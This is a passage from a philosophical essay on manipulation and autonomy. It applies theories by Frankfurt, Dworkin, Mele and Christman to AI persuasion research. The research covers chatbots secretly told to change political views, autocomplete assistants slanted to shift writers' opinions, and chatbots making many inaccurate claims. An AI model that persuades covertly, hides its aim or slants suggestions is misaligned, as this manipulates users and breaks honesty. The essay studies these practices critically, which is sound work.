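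Emile's reason for studying astronomy is sound, he discovered it himself, and he endorses it. By the boldest version of the own-reasons test, the tutor has not manipulated him, and by Frankfurt's theory the motive is his own. But the tutor has shaped both Emile's desires and much of his attitude to them. He could have used the same methods to raise a contented servant, who would endorse his servility just as sincerely.

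Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He argued that circumstances we don't control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they include another person's plans. He is right that nobody chooses their own upbringing. But when a child grows up loving the sea because he lives beside it, nobody is adjusting his surroundings to keep him interested. Emile's tutor keeps control over him by responding to his choices with changes to his surroundings that are meant to alter what he chooses.

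### How the motive arose

Gerald Dworkin tried to solve the problem by adding a condition that he called procedural independence. Endorsing a motive isn't enough if other people produced the endorsement by deception, manipulation or withholding relevant information. What matters is whether they improved the person's ability to reflect or undermined it. (He later dropped the requirement that a person endorse her motives, and gave more weight to her capacity to ask whether she does.)

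The tutor fails this condition when he pretends to be lost. The belonging exercise is harder to judge. The researchers withheld its purpose, but if it stopped students from treating every bad day as a sign that people of their race didn't belong, it improved their thinking about college. Dana's one-sided conversation withheld the developer's aim and didn't improve her thinking about the objections, while the two-sided one at least helped her consider both sides. Dworkin's condition therefore favours the two-sided conversation, which most people would probably prefer too. But we can't use the condition to decide whether the one-sided conversation was manipulative, because we need to know what manipulation is before we can apply it.

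Alfred Mele described the problem more exactly in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In his example, Ann is an unusually hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to the subject over many years. Her colleague Beth cares more about other things, until the dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Afterwards they have the same values and endorse them equally, but most people think that only Ann's are autonomous. Mele argues that the process undermined Beth's autonomy because it bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she is practically unable to shed.

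Nobody bypassed the students' capacities in this way. Walton and Cohen think the exercise worked outside conscious awareness, but the students read its message and thought about it. Even if they didn't notice that writing an essay had changed their outlook, they could have rejected the message later. Dana also did all her own thinking, and could cancel the appointment whenever she liked. By this standard, the exercise and both conversations respect autonomy.

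Emile is a harder case for Mele, because the tutor works through the boy's reasoning and strengthens it. But Mele adds that autonomous people need beliefs that let them deliberate in an informed way. He describes a king whose staff feed him false information so that he rules as they wish. The king has all his faculties and his own values, but he doesn't govern autonomously. Emile resembles this king, because he thinks the events his tutor stages are accidents. Dana is in a better position because she knew everything relevant about the sore arm and the bus, although this knowledge helped her little while she wasn't thinking about it.

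### Approval in hindsight

John Christman left more of the judgement to the person. He started, as Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, explains, from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories and added a historical condition about how people acquire their beliefs and desires. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argued that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three things are true:

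- She didn't resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Two years later, in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended the account from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. The belonging exercise needs that extension because it was supposed to change how students interpreted a bad day, not what they wanted. In later work he put more weight on whether the person would feel alienated from the attitude if she reflected on how she came to have it. We can therefore test hindsight endorsement by asking whether she would reject the attitude on learning where it came from.

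The earlier and later versions can give different results for the students. Yeager and Walton recommend stealth partly because people resist persuasion they notice. If a student would have resisted the exercise had she known its purpose, she fails the 1991 test. But she might well be delighted to learn its purpose at graduation, if she has decent grades and several close friends. Jordan, however, could reasonably resent having spent a year telling herself that her loneliness was normal when her college had given her so few chances to make friends.

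Whether Dana's attitude is her own depends largely on which attitude we ask about. She had worried about her father long before the conversation and wouldn't disown the worry on learning why the assistant had asked about benefits. None of the four theories gives us grounds to call that worry inauthentic. But the conversation helped produce her decision to book, and she might see that decision differently once she knew what the assistant had left out. If Dana has a complaint, it is about how much the worry influenced her when the assistant hadn't mentioned the sore arm or the bus. Theories that examine one motive at a time can easily miss this.

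The test's weak point is that the person judges the process with attitudes the process gave her. Beth would probably approve of her brainwashing, since she now thinks philosophy matters more than anything she lost. In Rousseau's example, the tutor explains to Emile, who is nearly grown up, how they have spent their years together, and Emile begs him to stay in charge. It isn't clear how many of the tricks the explanation covers, but a fuller one would probably have made Emile more grateful.

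Christman can reply that Beth's and Emile's approval doesn't count, because something has inhibited their self-reflection. This is plausible for Beth if the brainwashers left her unable to question her new values. But Emile reflects better than most people. His tutor taught him to reason carefully from standards the tutor chose, and it is hard to say what this inhibited without first explaining which upbringings leave people free.

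Another reply is to judge an influence by what the person would have thought of it beforehand. The 1991 test partly does this, since it depends on whether she would have resisted at the time. It handles Beth well, because the old Beth would have been horrified, but it doesn't help with Emile, whose tutor took charge of him as a baby. It can also count against good influences. Many adults are glad that someone made them learn to swim, even though they resisted at the time. Earlier views can also be the product of influence. A freshman's suspicion that people like her don't belong may come from years of stereotypes, so there is no obvious reason why it should rule out a later change of mind.

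Approval would be better evidence if it lasted. In his later work, Christman asks whether the person would accept the attitude on repeated reflection in different circumstances. A student who approved after a good term, a bad term and an argument with her room-mate would have tested the message against much of her life, but Emile would probably pass the same test.

We can also ask whether the person would have approved if the influence had pushed her the other way. Suppose a college wanted to get rid of unhappy students. It has them read accounts by people who left, found somewhere that suited them better and never looked back, then write essays about how their own doubts resemble those. Some of them leave, make friends elsewhere and are grateful when they learn about the exercise. Let A stand for "she approves on learning how it worked". Then:

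odds of fair influence given A = prior odds × P(A | fair) / P(A | unfair)

Approval is evidence that an influence was fair only to the extent that unfair influence is less likely to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of students would approve of the belonging exercise, which we take to be fair, and 85% would approve of the leaving exercise, which we take to be unfair. The ratio of these rates is about 1.06, so approval should move someone from even odds to about 51% confidence that the influence was fair. If only 30% would approve of the leaving exercise, the ratio is 3 and her confidence should rise to 75%.

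The control group in an experiment offers another way around the problem. Because students were assigned at random, those who didn't write about belonging are the best available guide to what the others would have thought without the exercise. Researchers could describe the whole procedure to the control group, including its hidden purpose, and ask whether they would have minded. They could also explain how much the exercise helps, since answers might otherwise reflect ignorance of its benefits. Walton and Cohen report asking participants whether they remembered the study, thought it had affected them and agreed with its message, which is different from asking whether they would have minded the procedure.

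Christman's test is more reliable for Dana than for Emile, because a short conversation about flu doesn't change her values, so she can judge it by nearly the same standards she had that morning. But having booked can still affect her verdict, since Nenkov and Gollwitzer's experiments suggested that people tend to defend decisions they have already made. A proper account of how she came to book would also have to mention that the assistant never asked what had put her off. She would then think of the sore arm and the bus, as she would have in the two-sided conversation, but she would already have an appointment to defend.

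## Political chatbots that ask questions instead of arguing

Most smokers have thought about quitting and most students have got over a bad day, so they can usually give reasons when asked. Drawing reasons out of political opponents is harder. A woman who thinks her country admits too many immigrants may have little to say in favour of admitting more. Someone who wants to change her mind has to draw out the few reasons she has or start supplying arguments. Since 2024, researchers have used chatbots to test both methods on thousands of people.

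### GPT-4 as an interviewer

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, report two online experiments that they ran in May 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4. One, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration. The other, with 1,819, was about how far schools should keep teachers' social and political views out of the classroom. Participants answered three policy questions, and then GPT-4 tried to move them away from the position they had taken. The researchers randomly assigned it one of four methods:

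- a single persuasive message, the same in approach for everyone
- a single message tailored to the person's age, religion, party and other details
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview.

A control group read or chatted about board games.

For the interview, the researchers told GPT-4 to help people convince themselves of the assigned position without introducing any new arguments. They expected this to work best, followed by the arguing conversation, the tailored message and the generic message, in that order. They reasoned that people defend strong opinions against unwelcome information, but that an interview lets them draw reasons to change their minds from their own experience.

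The prediction failed. The two kinds of message and the arguing conversation were about equally effective, and the methods that worked typically moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The interview was often the weakest of the four methods. It changed attitudes on education but had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The gaps between methods were too small to show that interviewing people is worse than sending them a message. But the interview is unlikely to be much better, because the experiments had enough participants to detect differences of about two points.

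GPT-4 may also have steered the interviews less than its instructions suggest. Argyle and colleagues plotted everything it wrote so that texts with similar meanings sat close together. With the other methods, texts pushing in a liberal direction were clearly separate from those pushing in a conservative one. In the interviews there was very little separation, because GPT-4 mostly responded to whatever people brought up. If it asked much the same questions whichever way it was supposed to lead people, the interviews were closer to two-sided elicitation than to one-sided elicitation. Their weak results would then resemble those of decisional balance in counselling.

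### Listening first, then arguing

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, run in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a reported total of 76,977 participants. The researchers used 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

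Each model received one of eight prompts. The most basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved them 2.29 points more. A prompt based on deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask about people's views and listen before making their case, was significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt.

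This result is weak evidence against elicitation because the wording of the prompt makes it a poor test. The prompt describes a canvasser skilled at "eliciting the user's views and perspectives on the issue". The model should begin with open-ended questions and reflect the answers back. Once it understands the person's main perspective, it should "THEN start to provide evidence, information, facts, context, or anecdotes" for the assigned position. The prompt mentions helping people "arrive at new conclusions through their own reflection", but it contains no instruction to ask them for reasons in favour of that position.

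So the model asked people for their views, and an opponent's views are mostly reasons against the position it was promoting. If Dana disliked the idea of flu vaccination and the assistant asked what she thought of it, she would talk about the sore arm and the bus. Research on self-persuasion suggests that this would harden her opposition, and the assistant would then have to argue against reasons she had just stated. The strategy may therefore have done poorly because it led opponents to talk themselves further into opposition. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that such strategies were less effective "as implemented by the LLMs in our context", and suggest that people may find a chatbot's listening less empathetic than a person's.

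Some evidence suggests that human listeners do no better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared chatbots with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. They ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The chatbots changed political attitudes more than any group of humans did, exceeding even the debaters by 4.6 points. The experiments don't show that arguing persuades people better than elicitation does, because the researchers had told the chatbots to supply information and most of the humans argued too.

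The human conversations are more relevant. In 71% of them, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The comparison groups open questions with storytelling, and the persuaders chose their own approach, so it can't isolate the effect of asking questions. But the researchers cite an experiment in which adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

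Supplying facts doesn't always help either. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried the same information prompt on two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They tested seven models on 19,145 participants in August and November 2025. Overall, the information prompt was no better than a plain instruction to persuade. In November it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but GPT-5 moved about 20% of people to its side with the plain prompt and only 11% with the information prompt.

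Chen and colleagues also found less attitude change in conversations where the chatbot challenged or rebutted the user. That could mean that arguing puts people off, or just that chatbots argue more with people who resist. A gentler approach might therefore work well with some models, but this finding doesn't settle it.

### Why did the interview do so little?

Unlike typical counselling clients, most of the people GPT-4 interviewed may not have had mixed feelings. About 70% started on the opposite side of the issue, and the rest were neutral. An opponent may have too few reasons for an interviewer to draw out.

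The earlier illustration of biased scanning shows how much this could matter. Suppose a woman already has in mind one reason for a policy and five against it, each worth 0.3 in log-odds. Her log-odds are −1.2, so she is about 23% confident that the policy is right. If an interviewer asks what might be good about it, she states the one reason she had already counted and stays at 23%. If a chatbot supplies four new reasons that she finds equally strong, she has five on each side and moves to 50%. The interviewer could raise her confidence only by getting her to lose sight of some objections, which is difficult if she has held them for years.

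If this explains the weak results, the interview should have done relatively better with neutral participants. Argyle and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods among people who started out neutral, or among those who started on either side. But the interviews included only 86 neutral people on immigration and 100 on education, too few to reveal a modest advantage. Someone may also choose the middle of the scale because she has never thought about teachers' politics and has no reasons on either side, not because she is torn. A better test would ask people to rate the strength of the case for a policy and the case against it separately, then interview those who find both strong.

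A smaller experiment with 336 people, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), suggests that moderates are easier to convince and that people with more extreme views may become entrenched. But its chatbots argued from political values rather than asking people for their reasons. If moderates are easier to move by any method, that wouldn't explain why the interview did worse than the other methods.

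A lack of reasons can't be the whole explanation. The tournament debaters and the people who improvised speeches in the early experiments had to find arguments for sides they hadn't chosen, because their task required it. Someone talking to GPT-4 could say that she saw nothing good about more immigration, and GPT-4 wasn't allowed to suggest anything. Asking her to write down the best case a sensible person could make for it might have changed her mind more than a sympathetic interview did.

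Six turns may also have been too few. The conversations in these experiments lasted a few minutes at most, much less than most smokers spent with MIBot. An interviewer has to find out what someone thinks before it can draw out the useful parts of it, while a chatbot that argues can start arguing in its first message. But the arguing conversation also had six turns, and it did no better than a single message. In the larger British experiments, where people could continue for up to ten turns, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. More time may help, but none of these experiments assigned people to shorter or longer interviews, so nobody knows how much it would help an interviewer.

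GPT-4 may have been a mediocre interviewer. MIBot, which ran on a later model, may have followed the counselling method much more closely. The models that beat the champion debaters in 2025 and 2026 are far more capable than the GPT-4 of May 2024, but the researchers had them supply information. The evidence here on chatbots that only elicit reasons about politics comes from one old model, so it doesn't show that current models can't do it well.

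The timing of the measurement could matter as well. Argyle and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the conversation, when a supplied argument is still fresh. In the comparison with human experts, the chatbots' effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. An interview with a weak immediate effect might have a more lasting one, since people tend to remember their own reasons. Researchers would have to contact the participants again to find out.

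### Does a weak effect show respect?

The interview may have had little effect because it respected people's views. It couldn't persuade an opponent of immigration who had no reasons of her own to change her mind, and perhaps a respectful method shouldn't be able to. GPT-4's arguments could persuade her whether or not they related to anything she already cared about.

But an interview can be manipulative even if it has little effect. GPT-4 had the same goal in all four conditions, and in the interviews it also received people's personal details, with an instruction not to mention them explicitly. In the larger British experiments, every prompt told the model to hide its persuasive aim. If hiding an aim makes influence manipulative, the attempt is manipulative however little it achieves. The weak result also doesn't support the own-reasons test, because the strongest version of that test would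 count the interview as non-manipulative even if it had worked perfectly.

A method that respects people's reasons and one that does nothing will look the same among opponents. They should give different results among people who have good reasons on both sides, if researchers randomly choose which way the interviewer leans. This works like asking Dana the opposite question. The interviewer is deciding the outcome if people's views shift whichever way it leans, but not if they end up with much the same views either way.

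Argyle and colleagues came close to running this test. In the education experiment, they randomly assigned neutral participants to be persuaded in one direction or the other. With 100 of them in the interview group, though, there were only about 50 for each direction, which isn't enough to detect an effect of a few points. (On immigration, a programming error meant that GPT-4 pushed every neutral participant in the liberal direction.)

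On education, both the interview and the arguing conversation also made people more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, while the single messages didn't. Argyle and colleagues think this may be because GPT-4 often appealed to tolerance in those conversations. Even if they're right, the participants' greater respect for their opponents doesn't show that GPT-4 treated the participants with respect.

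### Getting people to act

Dana was already mildly in favour of an appointment, and her developer mainly wants her to book one, not to change her opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, chatbots tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

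The first experiment, in September 2025, used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. The second, in March 2026, used GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared eight strategies. The table shows four of those strategies.

| Strategy | Increase in people signing |
|---|---|
| Information about the issue | 16.2 points |
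| Drawing out a series of commitments | 20.6 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Any mixture of the strategies | 23.7 points |

Giving people information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. The differences in signing were modest, though, and information still worked well. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't yet support a petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Supporters don't need convincing, so more facts may give them little extra reason to act.

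Drawing out commitments looks very like elicitation, because the person makes each statement herself. The chatbot led people from values they shared with the campaign to stated intentions and then to explicit pledges, so that signing would seem consistent. The tactic fits Amrhein's finding that clients' commitments in counselling predict their behaviour better than the reasons they give.

A woman who tells a chatbot that she cares about child poverty has stated a reason to sign. But if she then says that she is the kind of person who acts on her values, she has made a pledge rather than given another reason. When the chatbot asks whether she will sign, she may agree partly because refusing would make her look like a hypocrite. Under the own-reasons test, only the influence that works through her concern about poverty could count as non-manipulative, and a transcript wouldn't show how large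 that part was. On the view that manipulation is pressure, the pledge and the request that follows it are the suspicious steps.

Planning questions are easier to defend when someone has already decided. If Dana wants the vaccination but keeps forgetting, "Which day could you go?" is useful, and almost nobody would object to it. If she is undecided, the same question skips the decision. To distinguish the two cases, the assistant must first ask whether she wants to go, but a developer who measures success by bookings has little reason to add that question.

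Some facts move people to act. In the comparison with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children by telling them what individual donations achieve. It raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. Given this, the petition results suggest that for someone who already supports a cause, facts about what an action would accomplish may matter more than facts about the problem. They don't show that people act only on what they say themselves.

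### Facts that may be false

A supplied fact can give people a reason they couldn't have found on their own. People can also challenge it, which is one way supplying arguments seemed more respectful than asking for them. But both advantages depend on whether the fact is true and whether the listener can tell.

In the British experiments on attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims made by the chatbots. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model and prompt were less accurate. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. That is roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation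 with the information prompt and about two with the others.

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making so many claims. One kind of training made the smaller and larger Llama models about five points more accurate without making them less persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to make a chatbot more truthful without losing much influence, but optimising only for influence would probably make it less truthful.

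Listeners can't be relied on to catch the errors. They can check the answer to a logic puzzle in their heads, but not a statistic about asylum claims. In the comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The chatbots also wrote nearly 300 words per reply and sent them almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

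A persuader who overwhelms someone with claims she can't check hardly helps her judge for herself. An interview that supplies no facts may treat her better than that persuader does, since it at least doesn't mislead her about the world. But this is an objection to careless claims, and it doesn't apply to a nurse who tells Dana one true, relevant fact and where to check it.

The accuracy figures also cover only what the chatbots claimed, not what users said. A chatbot that introduces no arguments can get a perfect accuracy score while people persuade themselves with false beliefs. If Dana is wrong that flu kept her off work, a fact-checker who read only the chatbot's messages would find nothing to correct.

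## Writing assistants that suggest the user's own words

A chatbot transcript shows which claims came from the chatbot and which from the person, but a finished text doesn't show which claims came from a writing assistant. When the writer pauses, the software offers a continuation in grey, and she can press tab to accept it or keep typing. Whatever she accepts appears under her name, among sentences she wrote herself.

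Research on whether these suggestions change opinions began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and the others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that was secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's opinion once she had argued for it firmly, so the researchers also inserted a hidden reminder of the instructions before her latest sentence.

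People with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side. They did much of the writing themselves, accepting no suggested text in 63% of their sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far the other way (d ≈ 0.2 for both). But the experiment covered only one topic, and the researchers hadn't measured anyone's opinion beforehand.

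### Half a point out of five

Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers published two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in Science Advances in March 2026. As Dolan reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 of them wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote with a GPT-3.5 assistant that favoured testing and suggested phrases of about 24 words. Others first read a list of the AI's arguments for testing, and a control group wrote without help. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group.

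In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing with an assistant, this time GPT-4. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the assistant leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's didn't. Since the assistant was liberal on some topics and conservative on others, a general drift to the left or right can't explain the result.

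Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view." The assistant then supplied both a conclusion, that the death penalty should be illegal in America, and an argument for it, that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment.

About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. The question combines two judgments, and someone could find every suggestion reasonable without considering whether they were balanced. But the 2023 experiment used the same wording, and people there noticed the slant more often when they disagreed with it. Of those whose view the assistant contradicted, 30% said its suggestions weren't reasonable and balanced, compared with 10% of those whose view it supported.

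### Typing the words or seeing the ideas

People may have changed their minds because of what they had written. They might have adjusted their opinions to relieve dissonance, or inferred them from their own essays, as self-perception theory says people do when their views are vague. But the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words also shifted their opinions, which accepting suggestions can't explain. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions from an assistant that disagrees with them, so these participants had probably started out further from the assistant's position than most, which makes their shift more striking.

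People who read the AI's arguments as a list shifted less than people who met similar arguments as suggestions. This is some evidence that seeing some ideas and not others wasn't enough to produce the whole effect, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that making biased information easier to recall doesn't fully explain it. But people saw the list only once, before they started writing, while the suggestions appeared whenever they paused to think and fitted the sentence they were writing. The suggestions may have worked better because of their timing.

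*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that timing matters. The researchers interviewed 19 people who watched replays of their own writing sessions, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People using an assistant had suggestions on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session. Several interviewees said that a suggestion had arrived while they were still working out what they thought about social media, and that they then considered whether they agreed with it instead. One said of misinformation and hate speech, "I wouldn't have thought of these things". Even people who disliked a suggestion often argued against it, so the suggestion still determined their subject.

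The reanalysis shows the same pattern in people's own typing. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they typed themselves. Some of this correlation must come from the writer's topic influencing the suggestions, because an assistant continues whatever the writer has begun. But people were randomly assigned to an assistant, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

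People may also have treated the suggestions as a sign of what others think. Autocomplete is supposed to predict likely words, so a writer could reasonably take "the death penalty should be illegal" to be what most people would say next. Most participants in the 2023 experiment thought the assistant was knowledgeable, even when it contradicted them, which might have made them defer to it. But Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought other people believed, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the later experiments weren't designed to identify a mechanism. The best explanation so far seems to be a kind of biased scanning in which the assistant does part of the scanning. Writing about the ideas it suggests probably strengthens the effect.

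### Warnings before and after

In the experiment on four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. The tournament debaters' beliefs also moved, even though they knew why they had looked for arguments on one side. A writer who has been warned knows that her thinking may be lopsided, but she still lacks the ideas that would otherwise have occurred to her in those two minutes.

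Warnings can make a chatbot that argues openly less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), talking to a chatbot about a misconception reduced people's agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was only 0.86 among people who had received the stronger of two messages about the chatbot's political bias. They could tell which arguments were the chatbot's and discount them, which is harder to do with arguments they typed themselves. In this case, discounting the chatbot's arguments meant keeping more of a false belief.

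A warning may also change how people use an assistant without protecting their opinions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that 149 writers in India and the United States relied less on an assistant's suggestions after learning about its supposed values. But relying less on suggestions may not be enough if people's opinions shift even when they accept none.

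### From a blank page to a finished sentence

Suppose Dana is writing to her brother about getting a flu shot, and the company that makes her email program wants her to get one. If she starts from a blank page, she might write, "I think I'll go, because I worry about Dad." If the program first asks how the shot might benefit her, she might write the same thing. In the second case, the company has chosen which side she thinks about, but she has found the reason herself.

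Suppose she types "I think I'll go, because" and the program, which has read her old emails, offers "I worry about Dad". If she accepts, the program has stated the reason before she did, but she had already written about that worry herself, so the suggestion just saves her some typing. If it offers "it takes pressure off the hospitals" instead, she might accept that too, because it's true, but the program would have given her a reason she had never considered.

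Finally, the program might offer a complete sentence: "I'm going to have it, because protecting other people matters more to me than a sore arm." This contains a reason, an objection, a judgement about which matters more, and a decision. Dana may agree with all of it, but she hasn't weighed the reason against the objection herself, so this suggestion replaces more of her thinking than any of the earlier ones.

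So the amount of text the software supplies is only a rough guide to whose reason it is. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine someone at a conference trying to say what is wrong with a philosopher's prose. A colleague suggests "abstruse", which is just the word she wanted for an opinion she already held. By contrast, the single word "hospitals" could give Dana a consideration she had never had.

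A reason the program suggests can also become the user's own. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted a bland sentence about social media connecting people, then felt he should explain how, and wrote about his own experience. If "hospitals" reminds Dana of the night her father spent on a trolley in a corridor, that reason is as much hers as any she thought of unprompted. But the program still chose which reason to suggest. If it had offered "it's forty minutes on the bus", she would have had plenty to add to that too.

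Writers report less sense of ownership when they accept suggestions, but *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that they regained some of it when the software imitated their style. The suggestions still came from the software, so how much the words feel like the writer's own doesn't settle the question either.

### Who can tell afterwards

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested software that wrote whole paragraphs. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposal. An AI model then wrote another paragraph, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own. Most people preferred the AI's version even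 when the model had received only their rating, a number from 0 to 100, and had to guess their reasons.

They may have had good reason. About half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own, and many people do struggle to put a view into words. However, readers who didn't know which paragraphs the AI had written thought its versions came from people with more extreme and more confident opinions. Writers had said they didn't want software to make them look more extreme. In a follow-up study, disclaimers about this didn't change how often people edited or which version they chose.

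Writers can also forget where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the sea and to write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with some of the ideas and some of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with each idea on their own or with AI.

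| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | AI | 64% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| AI | Participant | 38% |

When people had put the AI's idea into their own words, they usually remembered it as their own, so they did worse than chance at identifying its source. The ideas were suggestions for cleaning up the oceans, not reasons for political opinions, but people's memory of the source was worst in the situation Bhat and colleagues describe, where software supplies the idea and the writer elaborates on it.

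This makes the own-reasons test harder to apply, because a transcript no longer shows who stated each reason. If pressing the tab key counts as stating a reason, a company can write Dana's reasons for her and still pass the boldest version of the test. If only the words she types count, a log of her keystrokes could identify them. But a secretly biased assistant still moved the opinions of the participants who accepted none of its suggestions and typed every word of their essays. Applying the test would therefore require knowing who thought of each idea, which a log can't show and Dana may not remember. The modest version works no better, because her reasons are hardly evidence that anyone respected her judgement if the software could have produced the same email from a number.

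### Borrowed words

A defender of writing assistants can reply that people have always borrowed their words, and that hardly anyone would have reasons of their own if those reasons had to be original. Dana heard her rumour about the poor match from somebody, and most people first got their political arguments from a newspaper or a parent.

That is right, so borrowing words is not objectionable in itself, but it matters how the lender chooses them. The colleague who offered "abstruse" was trying to find the word the speaker wanted. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo contrast this with the case of a diner whose smart glasses whisper the name of a white wine while she hesitates over the list. The wine suits the fish and her taste, and she might have picked it herself, but two others on the list would also suit, and the maker of this one has paid for the suggestion. She gets a wine she likes without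 knowing that wines were competing to be suggested to her.

The defender can add that accepting a suggestion is itself a judgement. The experiments on selective laziness suggest it might even be a better judgement than the one Dana makes about her own ideas, since people examine a stranger's argument more critically than one they have just produced. Participants using writing assistants did turn down many suggestions, but those who accepted them often applied a low standard. One accepted a sentence as long as it didn't contradict what he was going to say, and two eventually began pressing the tab key before they had finished reading.

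Making people justify their choices seems to help them judge whether each suggestion is sound. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students who had to write down why they were adopting an AI's revisions became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, though some treated the task as a formality. But justifying each choice doesn't help when the suggestions are all sound and all on one side. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another, explaining, "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!"

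Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on both sets of autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he at least knows the seed of the idea is his. Röttger and colleagues had participants write their own paragraphs first, and most still chose the AI's. But they chose with both paragraphs in front of them, so they could see what the AI's left out.

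## What developers' rules and EU law test for

The rules set by EU lawmakers and the companies that build AI assistants are about the methods an assistant uses, what it hides and, in the EU, how much harm it does. Neither the lawmakers nor the companies have adopted the own-reasons test, and under any of their rules it makes little difference whether Dana or the assistant states a reason first.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

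Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). It trains the models on the document and treats it as the final authority on how they should behave.

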